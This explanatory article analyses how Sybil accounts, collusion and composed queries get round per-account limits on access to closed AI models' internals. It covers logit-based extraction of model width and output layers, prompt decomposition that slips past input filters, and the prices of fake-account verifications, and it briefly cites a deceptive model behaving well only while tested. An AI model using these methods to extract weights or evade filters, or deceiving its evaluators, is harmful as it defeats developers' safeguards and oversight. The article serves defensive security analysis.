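# Sybil accounts, collusion and query composition against per-researcher limits on access to closed AI models

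## Access to a closed model's internals and the limits placed on it

A closed model is an AI model whose developer keeps the weights, the numbers that training produces, to itself. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's flagship GPT models are closed: the public sends text and gets text back, while the network stays on servers the company controls. Researchers who study how such networks work also want to measure what happens inside the model while it runs, and a laboratory that agrees to this has to decide how much each of them may ask. The obvious rule is a cap per researcher, but the cap applies to a login, while the harm depends on how many answers one person or group collects. Laboratories have published very little about limits on internal access, so most of the evidence on this weakness comes from text-only AI services, statistical databases, genomic data services and advertising measurement.

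### Weights, activations, gradients and output scores

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces of text that it represents as lists of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies these lists by its weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. The weights stay the same for every input, while the intermediate results, called activations, change with each one. After the last layer, the model assigns a score, or logit, to every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the service draws the next token from them. A gradient lists how much a chosen quantity, such as the logit for the token "yes", would rise or fall with a small change in each activation or weight.

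Anyone who holds the weights can compute the activations, gradients and output scores. Most interpretability research (the study of what a network's internal numbers represent) needs only those three, not a copy of the weights. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a model internally marks a sentence as false. She collects activations for a thousand true and a thousand false sentences, fits a simple classifier to them and tests it on new sentences. If it works, she shifts the activations along the direction the classifier found and checks whether the model's answer changes. Gradients shorten the search for activations that affect the answer, because one computation estimates the effect of every activation at once. Output scores reveal shifts too small to alter the text. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), the full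 output distribution and the internal states are enough for many interpretability questions but not all; questions about the role of training data often also require the data itself, or checkpoints, which are states of the model saved during training.

Safety is another reason to want access to a model's internals. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for safety risks, points out that a deceptive model which recognises a test may behave well during it and differently afterwards. Evaluators look for such recognition mainly in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. This method misses any recognition that the model doesn't put into words, which would be detectable only in the activations, if at all.

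*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) gives the usual names for degrees of access. With black-box access, a user sends inputs and sees outputs. White-box access includes the weights. Grey-box access covers the range in between. The form closest to white-box is "de facto white-box" access, which lets a user run any process on the model indirectly but not copy its parameters. Here, "internal access" means permission to query activations, gradients or full output scores without receiving the weights. The technology for this already exists. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a system in which a researcher writes an experiment as a graph of interventions and a remote server runs it on a large model. That system serves open-weight models, so it does not need to keep the weights secret.

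### What the laboratory protects

The first concern is the weights, because a person with a copy could run the model outside the developer's monitoring and train its refusals away. Keeping the weights on the developer's server does not fully protect them, because answers about the model's internals carry information about the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that activations and gradients make a model easier to reverse engineer, and cites earlier work on recovering internal parameters, embedding layers and even weights. It adds that developers can reduce the risk by providing such access through an interface that keeps the parameters on their own machines, or by having evaluators work on site.

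A gradient query can reveal more about a model than an output query. If a model is a weighted sum, f(x) = w·x, with a thousand weights, an outsider who sees only outputs can recover w with a thousand queries, one per weight. The gradient of f with respect to the input is w itself, so a single gradient query reveals all the weights. A language model is not a weighted sum, and one gradient reveals far less of it, but a query limit that is sensible for output scores may still be much too generous for gradients.

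The second secret is the training data, which can contain personal, licensed or commercially confidential text. Models memorise some of this data. Developers also keep their training methods secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

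The third is how the safeguards work, meaning both the training that makes a model refuse and the separate classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. Activations can show which internal signal accompanies a refusal, and gradients can show how to edit a prompt so that the signal stays low. Anthropic protected similar information in a different setting, a spring 2026 pilot that let three outside institutions query its records of how people use Claude. It shared most categories of misuse that turned up but altered or removed those that described how users had bypassed the safeguards, which made up less than 5% of the categories in each study.

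A cap on queries protects some of these secrets better than others. The weights are so large that an attacker needs a great many answers to reconstruct any substantial part of them, so a cap can hinder the attack. But one lucky answer can reveal a memorised record or a gap in a safeguard, well within any cap that leaves room for research.

### How a per-account limit works

A researcher logs in, and the service ties the session to an account. She sends a query, for example a sentence together with a request for the activations of layer 20. Before running the model, the server checks the account's counter against its limit. If the query fits within the limit, the server runs the model, returns the numbers and adds the query's usage to the counter. Otherwise, it refuses the query. The operator can measure usage by the number of queries, the quantity of numbers returned, or an estimate of leakage,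 which is how much a set of answers reveals about what the operator is protecting. The choice matters because a query for every layer returns far more data than a query for one.

Rate limits and query budgets can look alike to a researcher. A rate limit caps queries per period and resets when the period ends, while a query budget caps the total and does not reset unless the operator resets it. A rate limit of 1,000 queries a day allows 365,000 in a year, but a researcher querying at that pace would exhaust a budget of 10,000 in ten days. Rate limits prevent server overload and slow extraction, but they do not limit how much can eventually be extracted.

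In both cases the counter tracks use by account, not by person. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) recommends that a research programme with many collaborators set up a single account for all of them. The counter doesn't show whether a busy account is used by one person or thirty, or whether thirty quiet accounts belong to thirty different people.

### Outside access in late 2026

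Outsiders who study the internals of a leading closed model do so under individual agreements with its developer. In March 2026, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* reported that no developer of a closed model was known to provide its internal states. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* records that developers had given METR access to their most capable internal models earlier that year, including raw chains of thought, but these are text rather than internal states. Companies brought in outside evaluators that autumn. Six METR staff now have access at Anthropic close to that of its own risk teams, excluding customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded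 assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Goodfire is to "analyze model internals", according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that nobody has defined the "deep access" it will get. Ordinary academics get only model outputs. Anthropic's researcher programme gives successful applicants $1,000 in credits for standard models, excluding nonpublic ones, and Anthropic offers up to $50,000 for scientific projects. These sums are subsidies, and researchers who run out can buy more credits. None of these programmes is known to set a per-researcher budget for queries on a closed model's internals. The published descriptions of embedded access mention limits on scope, staff and time, but private agreements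 may also limit the number of queries.

The closest thing to a query budget in this material is a shortage of reviewers. Anthropic's own teams refine their questions about usage data many times over several weeks. The outside partners in the usage-data pilot could not, because each new dataset needed a privacy review before release. They tested their questions on a public collection of conversations instead, but some that had worked there produced misleading categories on the real data. The partners saw only aggregated usage data, but a review queue for activations would limit researchers' questions in the same way.

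*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a scorecard for developers, gave credit for black-box access even if a developer limited the number of queries or chose who could make them, as long as the limits were transparent. A programme that opened internals to hundreds of academics would probably need caps of some kind, and would have to define what those caps measure.

### Differential privacy

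A cap that counts queries charges the same for a trivial question and a revealing one. The best-developed way to count leakage instead comes from the protection of statistical databases. It is called differential privacy, and it guarantees that the answers change little in probability when one record changes. Let M be the randomised procedure that produces answers, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

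$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

Epsilon (ε) limits how much the record can change the probability of any answer. At ε = 0, each answer is equally likely with either dataset, so the answers reveal nothing about the record. The guarantee weakens as ε grows.

Suppose a hospital's server records whether each patient smokes. When asked about a patient, it gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4. A smoker's record yields "yes" three times as often as a non-smoker's, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. One reply can move someone from even odds to 3 to 1, but never to certainty. The overall share of smokers can still be estimated. If 40% of all replies are "yes", about 30% of patients smoke. But a second, independently randomised reply about the same patient can raise the odds to 9 to 1. Composition theorems give the general rule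 for how such privacy losses add up.

All of this protects records in a dataset. It can therefore protect training data, and there it has a considerable advantage. If a developer trains the model itself under differential privacy, the guarantee covers the finished weights and everything anyone later computes from them, so no number of queries can wear it out. (The price is usually some loss of accuracy, and a secret that appears in many records gets weaker cover.)

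Differential privacy is harder to apply to a model's weights than to one record among many, because every answer depends on the weights and the purpose of internal access is to learn about them. Applying it requires deciding which pairs of models should be hard to tell apart. If this means any two models, a small ε forces every model to give nearly the same answers, which makes them useless for research. If it means only models with almost identical weights, the guarantee hides only tiny differences in the weights, and a thief may be content with an approximate copy. A useful definition would fall between these extremes and specify what is being protected, perhaps the ability to build a copy that performs above some level. Without such a definition, a laboratory's "epsilon budget" for its weights would give little information about how well they are protected.

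### Four ways to pool answers

However the operator measures leakage, a per-account limit holds only as long as the answers given to an account are not shared outside it. An account's principal is the person or organisation that actually controls it. The simplest way round the limit is for one principal to open several accounts, known as Sybil accounts, and appear to be several people. If each account is allowed 10,000 queries, a principal with ten accounts gets 100,000.

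Real researchers can also get around a per-researcher limit by sharing what each obtained, which is collusion. It does not require bad intent, since two co-authors who put their results in one folder have colluded. Identity checks cannot detect this because every identity is real.

Institutions also pool answers, through joint projects and through staff who serve several clients. Anthropic evidently tries to prevent this. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company withholds model architecture from its embedded evaluators because they may also work for other companies. METR's team there works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Both precautions apply to people and contracts, and counting queries would not have achieved the same thing.

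The remaining way around a per-researcher limit is to wait, which a researcher can do alone. If she saves her answers each time a rate limit resets, she accumulates more than the limit allows in any one period. A budget that never resets prevents this on her account, but a student who inherits her files could still add to them by getting his own account.

Accounts whose answers are collected in one place form a coalition, whether the accounts are fake or genuine. The risk to the protected secret depends on the total that the coalition holds.

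In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur concluded that false accounts are always possible without a logically centralised authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination. He considered peer-to-peer networks, in which computers deal with one another directly and no central register records who is who. A machine in such a network receives only messages from the others. It can test whether two names belong to two machines by setting each name a task that takes an ordinary machine's full effort and demanding both results at once. However, a party with the resources of ten ordinary machines can still pass as ten, and if the tests run at different times, one ordinary machine can take them in turn and pass as any number. Letting accepted names vouch for newcomers also fails once enough of the accepted names are false, because they can vouch for each other.

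A laboratory runs its service centrally, unlike a peer-to-peer network, so it can use the remedy that Douceur left open, a trusted agency that certifies identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* observes that certification depends on the authority ensuring that each entity has exactly one identity, and that Douceur gave no method for doing so. An e-mail address does not establish this, so the laboratory would need identity checks. Even a perfect authority would stop only false accounts, not the colleagues, institutions and patient individuals who get around the limits under their real names.

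## How harmless answers combine into a secret

Pooling matters because an operator can't make sure that every answer is harmless. What an answer reveals depends on what the person asking already has. Designers of statistical databases, which hold personal records but release only totals and averages, ran into this problem in the 1970s. A questioner can subtract one permitted answer from another, solve many answers together as a system of equations, or average out the noise that an operator adds for protection.

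### Subtracting

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) gives the example of a college with twelve employees whose salaries are confidential. A user can ask for the total salary of any group he can describe, but the system refuses if the group includes or leaves out fewer than two people. He wants to find Dodd's salary and knows that she is the only woman among the computer science professors. He asks for the total for the five women, which is $90,000, and then for the four women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. The system answers both questions, and the difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

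Neither total is more dangerous than the other, and he could have asked for them in either order. To refuse the second one, the system would need a record of the first. According to *Secure Databases* (1979), even the more sophisticated access controls of the time kept no history of what they had already given out. Even a history would not be enough, because the leak also depends on what the questioner knows from elsewhere. Someone who knows only that Dodd is a woman in the computer science department can't find her salary this way, because the department has two women.

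Denning and colleagues showed that raising the minimum group size rarely prevents this. A questioner can use a single medium-sized group, which they called a general tracker, to work out every total the system refuses to give. In the college, the men are such a group. The questioner asks for the total for everyone who is either a man or a female computer science professor ($119,000), and for the total for all women ($90,000). These add up to $209,000, which counts everyone once and Dodd twice. He then adds the totals for men and for women to get the whole payroll, $194,000. Subtracting this from $209,000 leaves Dodd's salary, $15,000.

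If the database has n people and the minimum group size is k, any group with between 2k and n − 2k members is a general tracker. The operator can rule these out only by setting k above a quarter of n. Even then, a pair of overlapping groups can serve the same purpose until k passes a third of n. At that point the system refuses about two thirds of all group sizes and has lost much of its use. The paper concluded that a database cannot both give exact statistics for arbitrary groups and keep individual records completely secret.

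### Solving

Subtraction is a simple case of solving linear equations. Suppose a system releases salaries only as totals for pairs of people. Ann and Bob together earn $30,000, and Bob and Cem earn $35,000. Ann might earn $10,000, Bob $20,000 and Cem $15,000, or Ann might earn $20,000, Bob $10,000 and Cem $25,000. Many other combinations also fit. If the system then discloses that Ann and Cem together earn $45,000, only the second combination fits. The third answer has the same form as the first two, but combined with them it reveals all three salaries. In general, n independent linear answers determine n unknowns.

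An operator might try to prevent this by adding a small error to each answer. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) studied how large the errors must be. Their database is a string of n bits, one per person, which could record who has a certain disease. A query names a group of people, and the answer is the number of ones among their bits, with an error of at most E.

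A questioner who has an answer for every possible group looks for any database that fits them all to within E and takes it as his candidate. Some people may be marked 1 in the candidate but really be 0. For this group, the candidate's count and the true count are both within E of the same answer, so they differ by at most 2E. The true count is zero, so the group has at most 2E members. The same argument limits the opposite mistake to 2E people, so the candidate is wrong about at most 4E people in all. With 1,000 people and answers off by up to 10, he gets at least 960 records right.

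Nobody could ask about all 2^n groups, so this argument alone doesn't pose a practical threat. But the main theorem shows that if the errors are well below √n, an efficient algorithm can rebuild almost the whole database from random queries, and the number of queries it needs grows only a little faster than n. Errors have to be around √n or larger to prevent this. For a million people, that is about 1,000, or 0.1% of the population, which most statistical work can tolerate. For 100 people, it is about 10, or 10%.

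*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014), quoted in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, gives the general rule that "giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." An operator can therefore give accurate answers to a few questions or vague answers to many. A query budget is an attempt to protect privacy by limiting the number of questions.

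### Averaging

Suppose the college adds random noise with a standard deviation of $10,000 to every total. Subtracting one noisy total from another raises the standard deviation of the noise to about $14,000, almost as large as Dodd's salary, so one pair of answers reveals very little about her.

But if the system draws fresh noise each time, the questioner can ask again. Independent errors partly cancel, and the average of n answers has a standard deviation of

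$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of one answer. With 100 answers to each question, the noise in each average falls to $1,000 and the noise in the difference to about $1,400. He now knows that Dodd earns roughly $15,000. Halving the error again would take 400 answers to each question, so averaging gets steadily more expensive, but no amount of independent noise stops it for good.

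The system could store its first noisy answer and repeat it whenever the question is repeated, but the questioner can then ask for the same number in other ways. For example, the total for all women is also the total for women in computer science plus the total for women in other departments. To prevent averaging, the system would have to recognise every such combination or correlate the noise across different questions. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) analysed a modern version of this problem, in which a service retrieves documents for a language model and adds independent noise to its search scores. The leakage about any one document grew with the square root of the number of accounts that pooled their results.

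### Adding up the leakage

Differential privacy turns these observations into rules for a budget. The basic composition theorem covers k answers about the same data, each of which is ε₀-differentially private. Together they are differentially private with

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = k\,\varepsilon_0.$$

The odds multiply, as they did with the hospital's two replies about one patient, so k factors of e^ε₀ give e^(kε₀). According to *Lecture 10* (Smith, 2025), nobody can hope to prove a better general bound without relaxing the definition of privacy.

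The usual relaxation, called (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small term δ to the right-hand side of the inequality that defines differential privacy. Loosely, δ is the chance that the limit set by ε fails. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2018) credits Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan with the advanced composition theorem, which uses this relaxation. In the form that *On Differentially Private Sampling from Gaussian and Product Distributions* (2023) gives, k answers that are each (ε₀, δ₀)-differentially private are together (ε₁, kδ₀ + δ₁)-differentially private, where

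$$\varepsilon_1 = \left(\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta_1)} + k\,(e^{\varepsilon_0}-1)\right)\varepsilon_0$$

and the operator chooses δ₁. When ε₀ is small, the square root dominates until k becomes very large, so the bound on leakage grows roughly as √k.

For 1,000 answers with ε₀ = 0.01, δ₀ = 0 and δ₁ set to one in a million, basic composition gives an ε of 10, and advanced composition gives (166.2 + 10.05) × 0.01, or about 1.8. Because ε is an exponent, the basic bound would allow the odds about a person to shift by a factor of 22,000, while the advanced bound allows a factor of about 6, apart from the small failure term. With fewer than about 30 such answers, basic composition gives the lower ε, and the operator can use that instead.

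Both theorems allow the questioner to choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. They also assume that each answer uses fresh randomness. Suppose instead that one answer is a salary plus a large random number, and another is that same random number. Each is harmless on its own, but subtracting the second from the first gives the exact salary. Neither formula would have predicted this leak.

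The results are upper limits, so the actual leakage may be lower. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves a limit for repeated queries and shows that it is exact by constructing a sequence of answers that reaches it. An operator can therefore calculate the worst case without overestimating it much, but it still has to decide how to divide the total. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this to dividing money, since more accuracy for one part of a system leaves less for the others. The formulas depend on how many answers went out, regardless of who received them.

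### What a language model's scores reveal about its width

Combining answers can also reveal facts about a model. For each prompt, a language model's last hidden layer produces a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The output layer multiplies this list by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while the width is only a few thousand, so the model computes the scores from a much shorter list of numbers.

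Consider a toy model with a width of 3 and a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E. The scores of A, B and C are the three hidden numbers themselves. The score of D is the first plus the second, and the score of E is the second plus the third. Four prompts might give these scores:

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
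| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The fourth row is the sum of the first three. Another prompt might need different weights, but its scores would always be a weighted sum of those three rows, because the model has only three hidden numbers. Anyone who collects enough rows will find exactly three independent ones and can conclude that the width is 3, which no single row reveals. Ordinary prompts are enough if they are varied, so a researcher who saved full scores from a routine experiment might already have the data to work out the width, even if she never meant to.

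In 2024 two groups independently used this fact on commercial models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission and found the width of each, which OpenAI confirmed. They also recovered the whole output layer of the two oldest models, up to a change of coordinates that the outputs do not determine. To protect the weights of the other three, they did not run that step on them and only estimated its cost.

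| OpenAI model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost of the width | Cost of the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld at OpenAI's request | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld at OpenAI's request | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

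The queries cost very little money, but there were a lot of them. At 1,000 queries a day, two million would take more than five years. So many were needed mainly because OpenAI's interface showed only a few scores at a time. For an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues needed only slightly more than 2,048 complete score lists. A service that gave researchers full output scores, as internal access might, would supply a complete list with each query. Finding the width of a model like ada would then take little more than 1,024 queries, well within a limit of 10,000.

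In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected nearly 6,000 score lists from a version of GPT-3.5 and estimated that the model's width was at most 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted answers would push the estimate up. They had no confirmation from OpenAI.

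Their paper also shows how shared answers can reduce the number of queries needed later. In the toy model, anyone who knows the three independent rows can work out the scores of D and E from those of A, B and C. For a model like GPT-3.5, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that such knowledge would cut the number of calls needed for a full score list from 20,000 to 800. One person could gather this knowledge and pass it to any number of others, who would then learn more from each query than the operator had allowed for.

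### How providers responded, and what later work adds

The 2024 attacks worked because users could see the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens and could raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their results privately, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. Removing the score adjustment would have been simpler, but developers use it to block unwanted words and control the form of the output.

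Finlayson and colleagues thought the providers need not change anything. They argued that knowing the width does not give a competitor the weights, and that the same property of the scores lets customers check whether a provider has quietly replaced or updated a model. Carlini and colleagues put more emphasis on defences but agreed that learning the output layer seemed to have no immediate practical consequences. They were more concerned that anyone could extract exact parameters from a production model at all.

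After the changes, OpenAI's interface still let users work out the scores of chosen tokens by making extra queries, according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025). The paper used such scores for a different purpose, to infer prompts that the operator had hidden.

In October 2025, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) published a more general result in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They found that the scores open models give to whole continuations of a text are also approximately weighted sums of a limited number of others. The width of the output layer does not explain the pattern in this case. On a small open model, they generated coherent continuations of a prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense, without sending it the original prompt during generation.

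The researchers pointed out that such a procedure could get around filters that screen prompts. A filter would receive only the unrelated prompts, and checking each one more carefully would not help. People can attempt something similar in plain language by splitting a harmful task into questions that look innocent. The researchers' result is approximate and comes from open models whose scores they could read freely, so it doesn't establish how well the method would work through a restricted commercial interface.

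Noise protects some of this information better than the rest, at least in a toy model. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) added independent noise to the scores of a toy model with a width of 64. The error in the recovered output layer grew in proportion to the noise, but the width remained visible at every level tested, even when the noise was about as large as the scores. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes perturbing the scores so that the count of independent lists comes out wrong, and notes that the perturbation must leave the model usable.

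### Where records and weights differ

Salary totals are linear in the salaries, so enough of them will always determine every salary. A language model's scores are linear only in the last hidden layer. The earlier layers involve non-linear functions, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method past the output layer. Khilar gives a reason to think more queries may not help. In one toy network, the inputs never exercised the part containing 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in an earlier matrix. Those weights could change without altering any output, so no one could recover them from outputs alone.

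This protection is weaker when researchers can see inside the model. It is much easier to work out what a layer does from the activations before and after it than from the model's final scores. Gradients can reveal even more. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 result in which gradients were enough to copy a small two-layer network almost exactly, but they add that existing methods of this kind do not scale to production language models. The 2024 attacks used output scores, so their failure to get past the last layer is weak evidence about what a coalition with internal access could learn.

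Replacing the model can also make old answers less useful. Finlayson and colleagues found that the scores from one training checkpoint did not fit the pattern of the checkpoints just before and after it, so answers about one version may not combine with answers about the next. Frequent updates therefore give a laboratory some protection, although the model's width may stay the same. Updating a hospital's records does not protect patients in this way, because an old diagnosis remains private.

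The largest difference is that revealing one correct salary is a breach, while revealing one correct weight is useless to an attacker, so limits on what answers reveal about a single record do not carry over to weights. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, aims for similar behaviour and can succeed even if the weights are completely different. The copy tends to improve gradually as answers accumulate, so there may be no single query whose refusal would have prevented the theft.

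## What extra accounts do to a per-account limit

Suppose a laboratory opens a model's internals to 40 research groups and allows each group's account 10,000 queries a month. It wants to protect a secret that anyone with 150,000 different answers can reconstruct. One account needs 15 months to collect that many. Five accounts need three months and 15 accounts need one month, without any account exceeding its limit.

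The numbers are invented, and real secrets rarely have such a sharp threshold. With distillation, for example, extra accounts would produce a better copy sooner. But the example is enough to work out how the limit, the waiting time and the number of accounts trade off.

### How many accounts it takes

Let Q be the number of answers that reveal the secret, L the limit per account in each period, and T the number of periods the principal is willing to wait. The number of accounts needed is

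$$A = \left\lceil \frac{Q}{L\,T} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a wait of four months, Q/(LT) is 3.75, so the principal needs four accounts.

Because L and T are multiplied together, waiting twice as long helps the principal as much as doubling the limit would. A query budget that never resets removes T from the formula. If the 10,000 queries were a total rather than a monthly allowance, the principal would need 15 accounts however long he waited. Replacing the model can also limit T if answers about the old version can't be combined with answers about the new one, as Finlayson and colleagues found for output scores. A laboratory that replaced its model every three months would then force the principal to use at least five accounts.

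The laboratory could also lower L, but to stop 15 accounts from collecting 150,000 answers within a year, it would have to cut the limit to 833 queries a month. Every group would lose more than 90% of its allowance, including groups that don't share answers. The laboratory would also have to guess the size of the largest coalition in advance, because 16 accounts could still collect 150,000 answers in a year under the new limit.

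### What the accounts cost

If p is the price of obtaining one account and c is the price of a query, the attack costs

$$C = A\,p + Q\,c.$$

This leaves out the principal's time and computing, but it helps to separate defences that are easy to confuse. Most of them raise only one part of the cost:

| Defence | What it raises | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the limit to 5,000 a month | A, the number of accounts | 30 accounts for a one-month attack instead of 15 |
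| A budget of 10,000 that never resets | A, for a patient principal | 15 accounts, however long the wait |
| Replacing the model every three months | A, for a patient principal | At least five accounts |
| Identity checks | p, the price of an account | Still 15 accounts for one month, but each costs more |
| Charging for queries | c, the price of a query | All 150,000 answers cost more, as do honest researchers' queries |
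| Doubling the noise in each answer | Q, the number of answers | 600,000 answers if the attack works by averaging, or 60 accounts for one month |

Identity checks raise the cost only for someone who needs more accounts than they already have. If 15 of the 40 groups decide to share their answers, each already has an account from the laboratory, so p is zero.

There is some evidence on the price of false accounts. Many online services text a code to new users to check that they have a phone number, and sellers offer to pass this check for false accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which records daily prices in this market for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a verification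 cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan over the year to July 2025. COTSI's *Methodology* puts the typical price at around 50 cents and lists OpenAI among the platforms for which sellers offer verifications.

The 15 accounts in the example would cost $3.90 at the American price and about $74 at the Japanese price. If a query costs one cent, the 150,000 queries cost $1,500, so even accounts at the Japanese price add only about 5% to that. Accounts would have to cost $100 each to double the price of the attack.

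When queries are very cheap, getting round the limit costs more than the queries. Carlini and colleagues found the width of OpenAI's ada model with fewer than 2 million queries, which cost $1. Under a limit of 10,000 queries a month per account, sending that many in one month would take up to 200 accounts. At $0.26 each, 200 accounts would cost $52, which is still not much of an obstacle.

These figures come from sellers' listings, and the purchases don't always work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's verifications worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. More importantly, the index measures only the price of passing a phone check, and a programme that asks for a university affiliation and a research plan requires much more. The index is good evidence that a phone check alone won't keep p high, but weak evidence about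 what a false research group would cost.

Evidence also suggests that rules and checks can change the price. The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules, although countries differ in other ways too. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, published in 2014, followed the market for Google accounts over ten months. It reports that prices fell by 30–40% as sellers found ways to avoid the cost of phone numbers, until Google penalised verifications from the phone carriers that sellers abused most. A check that is expensive to pass at first can become cheap, so the operator has to keep measuring p.

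### A coalition as one analyst

The formula for A treats 15 accounts as one account with 15 times the limit. This is correct for exact answers because a list of answers is equally useful whoever asked the questions. Burnat's preprint of May 2026 proves that it is also correct for answers with random noise, and works out the effect on a differential privacy guarantee.

Burnat studies a service that holds a separate collection of documents for each customer organisation and retrieves passages for a language model. The service scores every document by its similarity to each query, adds independent Gaussian noise (random errors that follow a bell curve) to the scores, and returns the few documents with the highest noisy scores. The noise is large enough to guarantee (ε_acc, δ_acc)-differential privacy over all the queries that any one account may send.

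In the threat model, the holders of k accounts want to learn whether a particular document is in the collection. Each account stays within its own limit, but the holders share everything they have learned so far, choose their queries together and combine all the answers in one calculation. In the main case, the accounts belong to the organisation whose documents they query. Outsiders can learn nothing this way unless the barrier between organisations has failed. When Burnat simulated such a failure, outside accounts did about as well as inside ones.

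The central lemma is that this coalition can learn exactly as much as one analyst with k times as many queries. The single analyst can label his queries as if they came from k different accounts and follow any plan the coalition could, in the same order and with the same information at each step. The noise depends on the query and the documents but not on the label, so his answers have the same probabilities as the coalition's and support the same inferences.

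The proof assumes that every answer has independent noise. Burnat adds that if the colluders shared randomness, the single analyst would learn at least as much as they would, so the result would still be a valid upper limit. This is true if two accounts receive identical noise, because the second answer adds nothing, but it isn't true for every kind of shared randomness. In the earlier example of a salary hidden by a random number, the second answer cancelled the noise completely.

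### Why leakage grows with the square root

To keep an account's n queries within its guarantee, the service allows each query

$$\varepsilon_q = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{acc}}}{\sqrt{2n\ln(1/\delta_{\text{acc}})}}.$$

By the lemma, the coalition counts as one analyst with kn queries. Advanced composition, the theorem that adds up many small leaks, then gives approximately

$$\varepsilon_k \approx \sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon_{\text{acc}} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_{\text{acc}}^2}{2\ln(1/\delta_{\text{acc}})}$$

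if the operator sets the theorem's extra failure term equal to δ_acc. The first part grows with the square root of the number of accounts for the same reason that averaging works slowly.

In Burnat's headline figures, a service with ε = 1 per account behaves like one with ε of about 3.16 against ten colluding accounts and 7.07 against fifty. These are √10 and √50, so they include only the first part of the formula. With δ_acc at one in a million, the second part adds about 0.36 for ten accounts and 1.81 for fifty, for totals of roughly 3.5 and 8.9. The difference matters for fifty accounts, where it raises the largest shift the bound allows in the odds about a document from a factor of about 1,200 to about 7,000. The failure probability also rises from one in a million to 11 in a million for ten accounts and 51 in a million for fifty.

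The square-root rule is a good approximation when √k times ε_acc is small. Burnat expects the attack's success to rise linearly with √k only while that product stays below about 1, and both headline figures are well above it. The figures give a reasonable rough indication of how quickly a per-account guarantee weakens, but an operator shouldn't use them as the guarantee itself.

The rule can also be used to set a per-account limit that allows for a coalition of a given size. If the laboratory in the running example used this kind of noise and wanted ε to stay near 1 even if all 40 groups pooled their answers, it would have to set ε_acc to 1/√40, or about 0.16. Each answer would then need more than six times as much noise as under a limit that ignored collusion.

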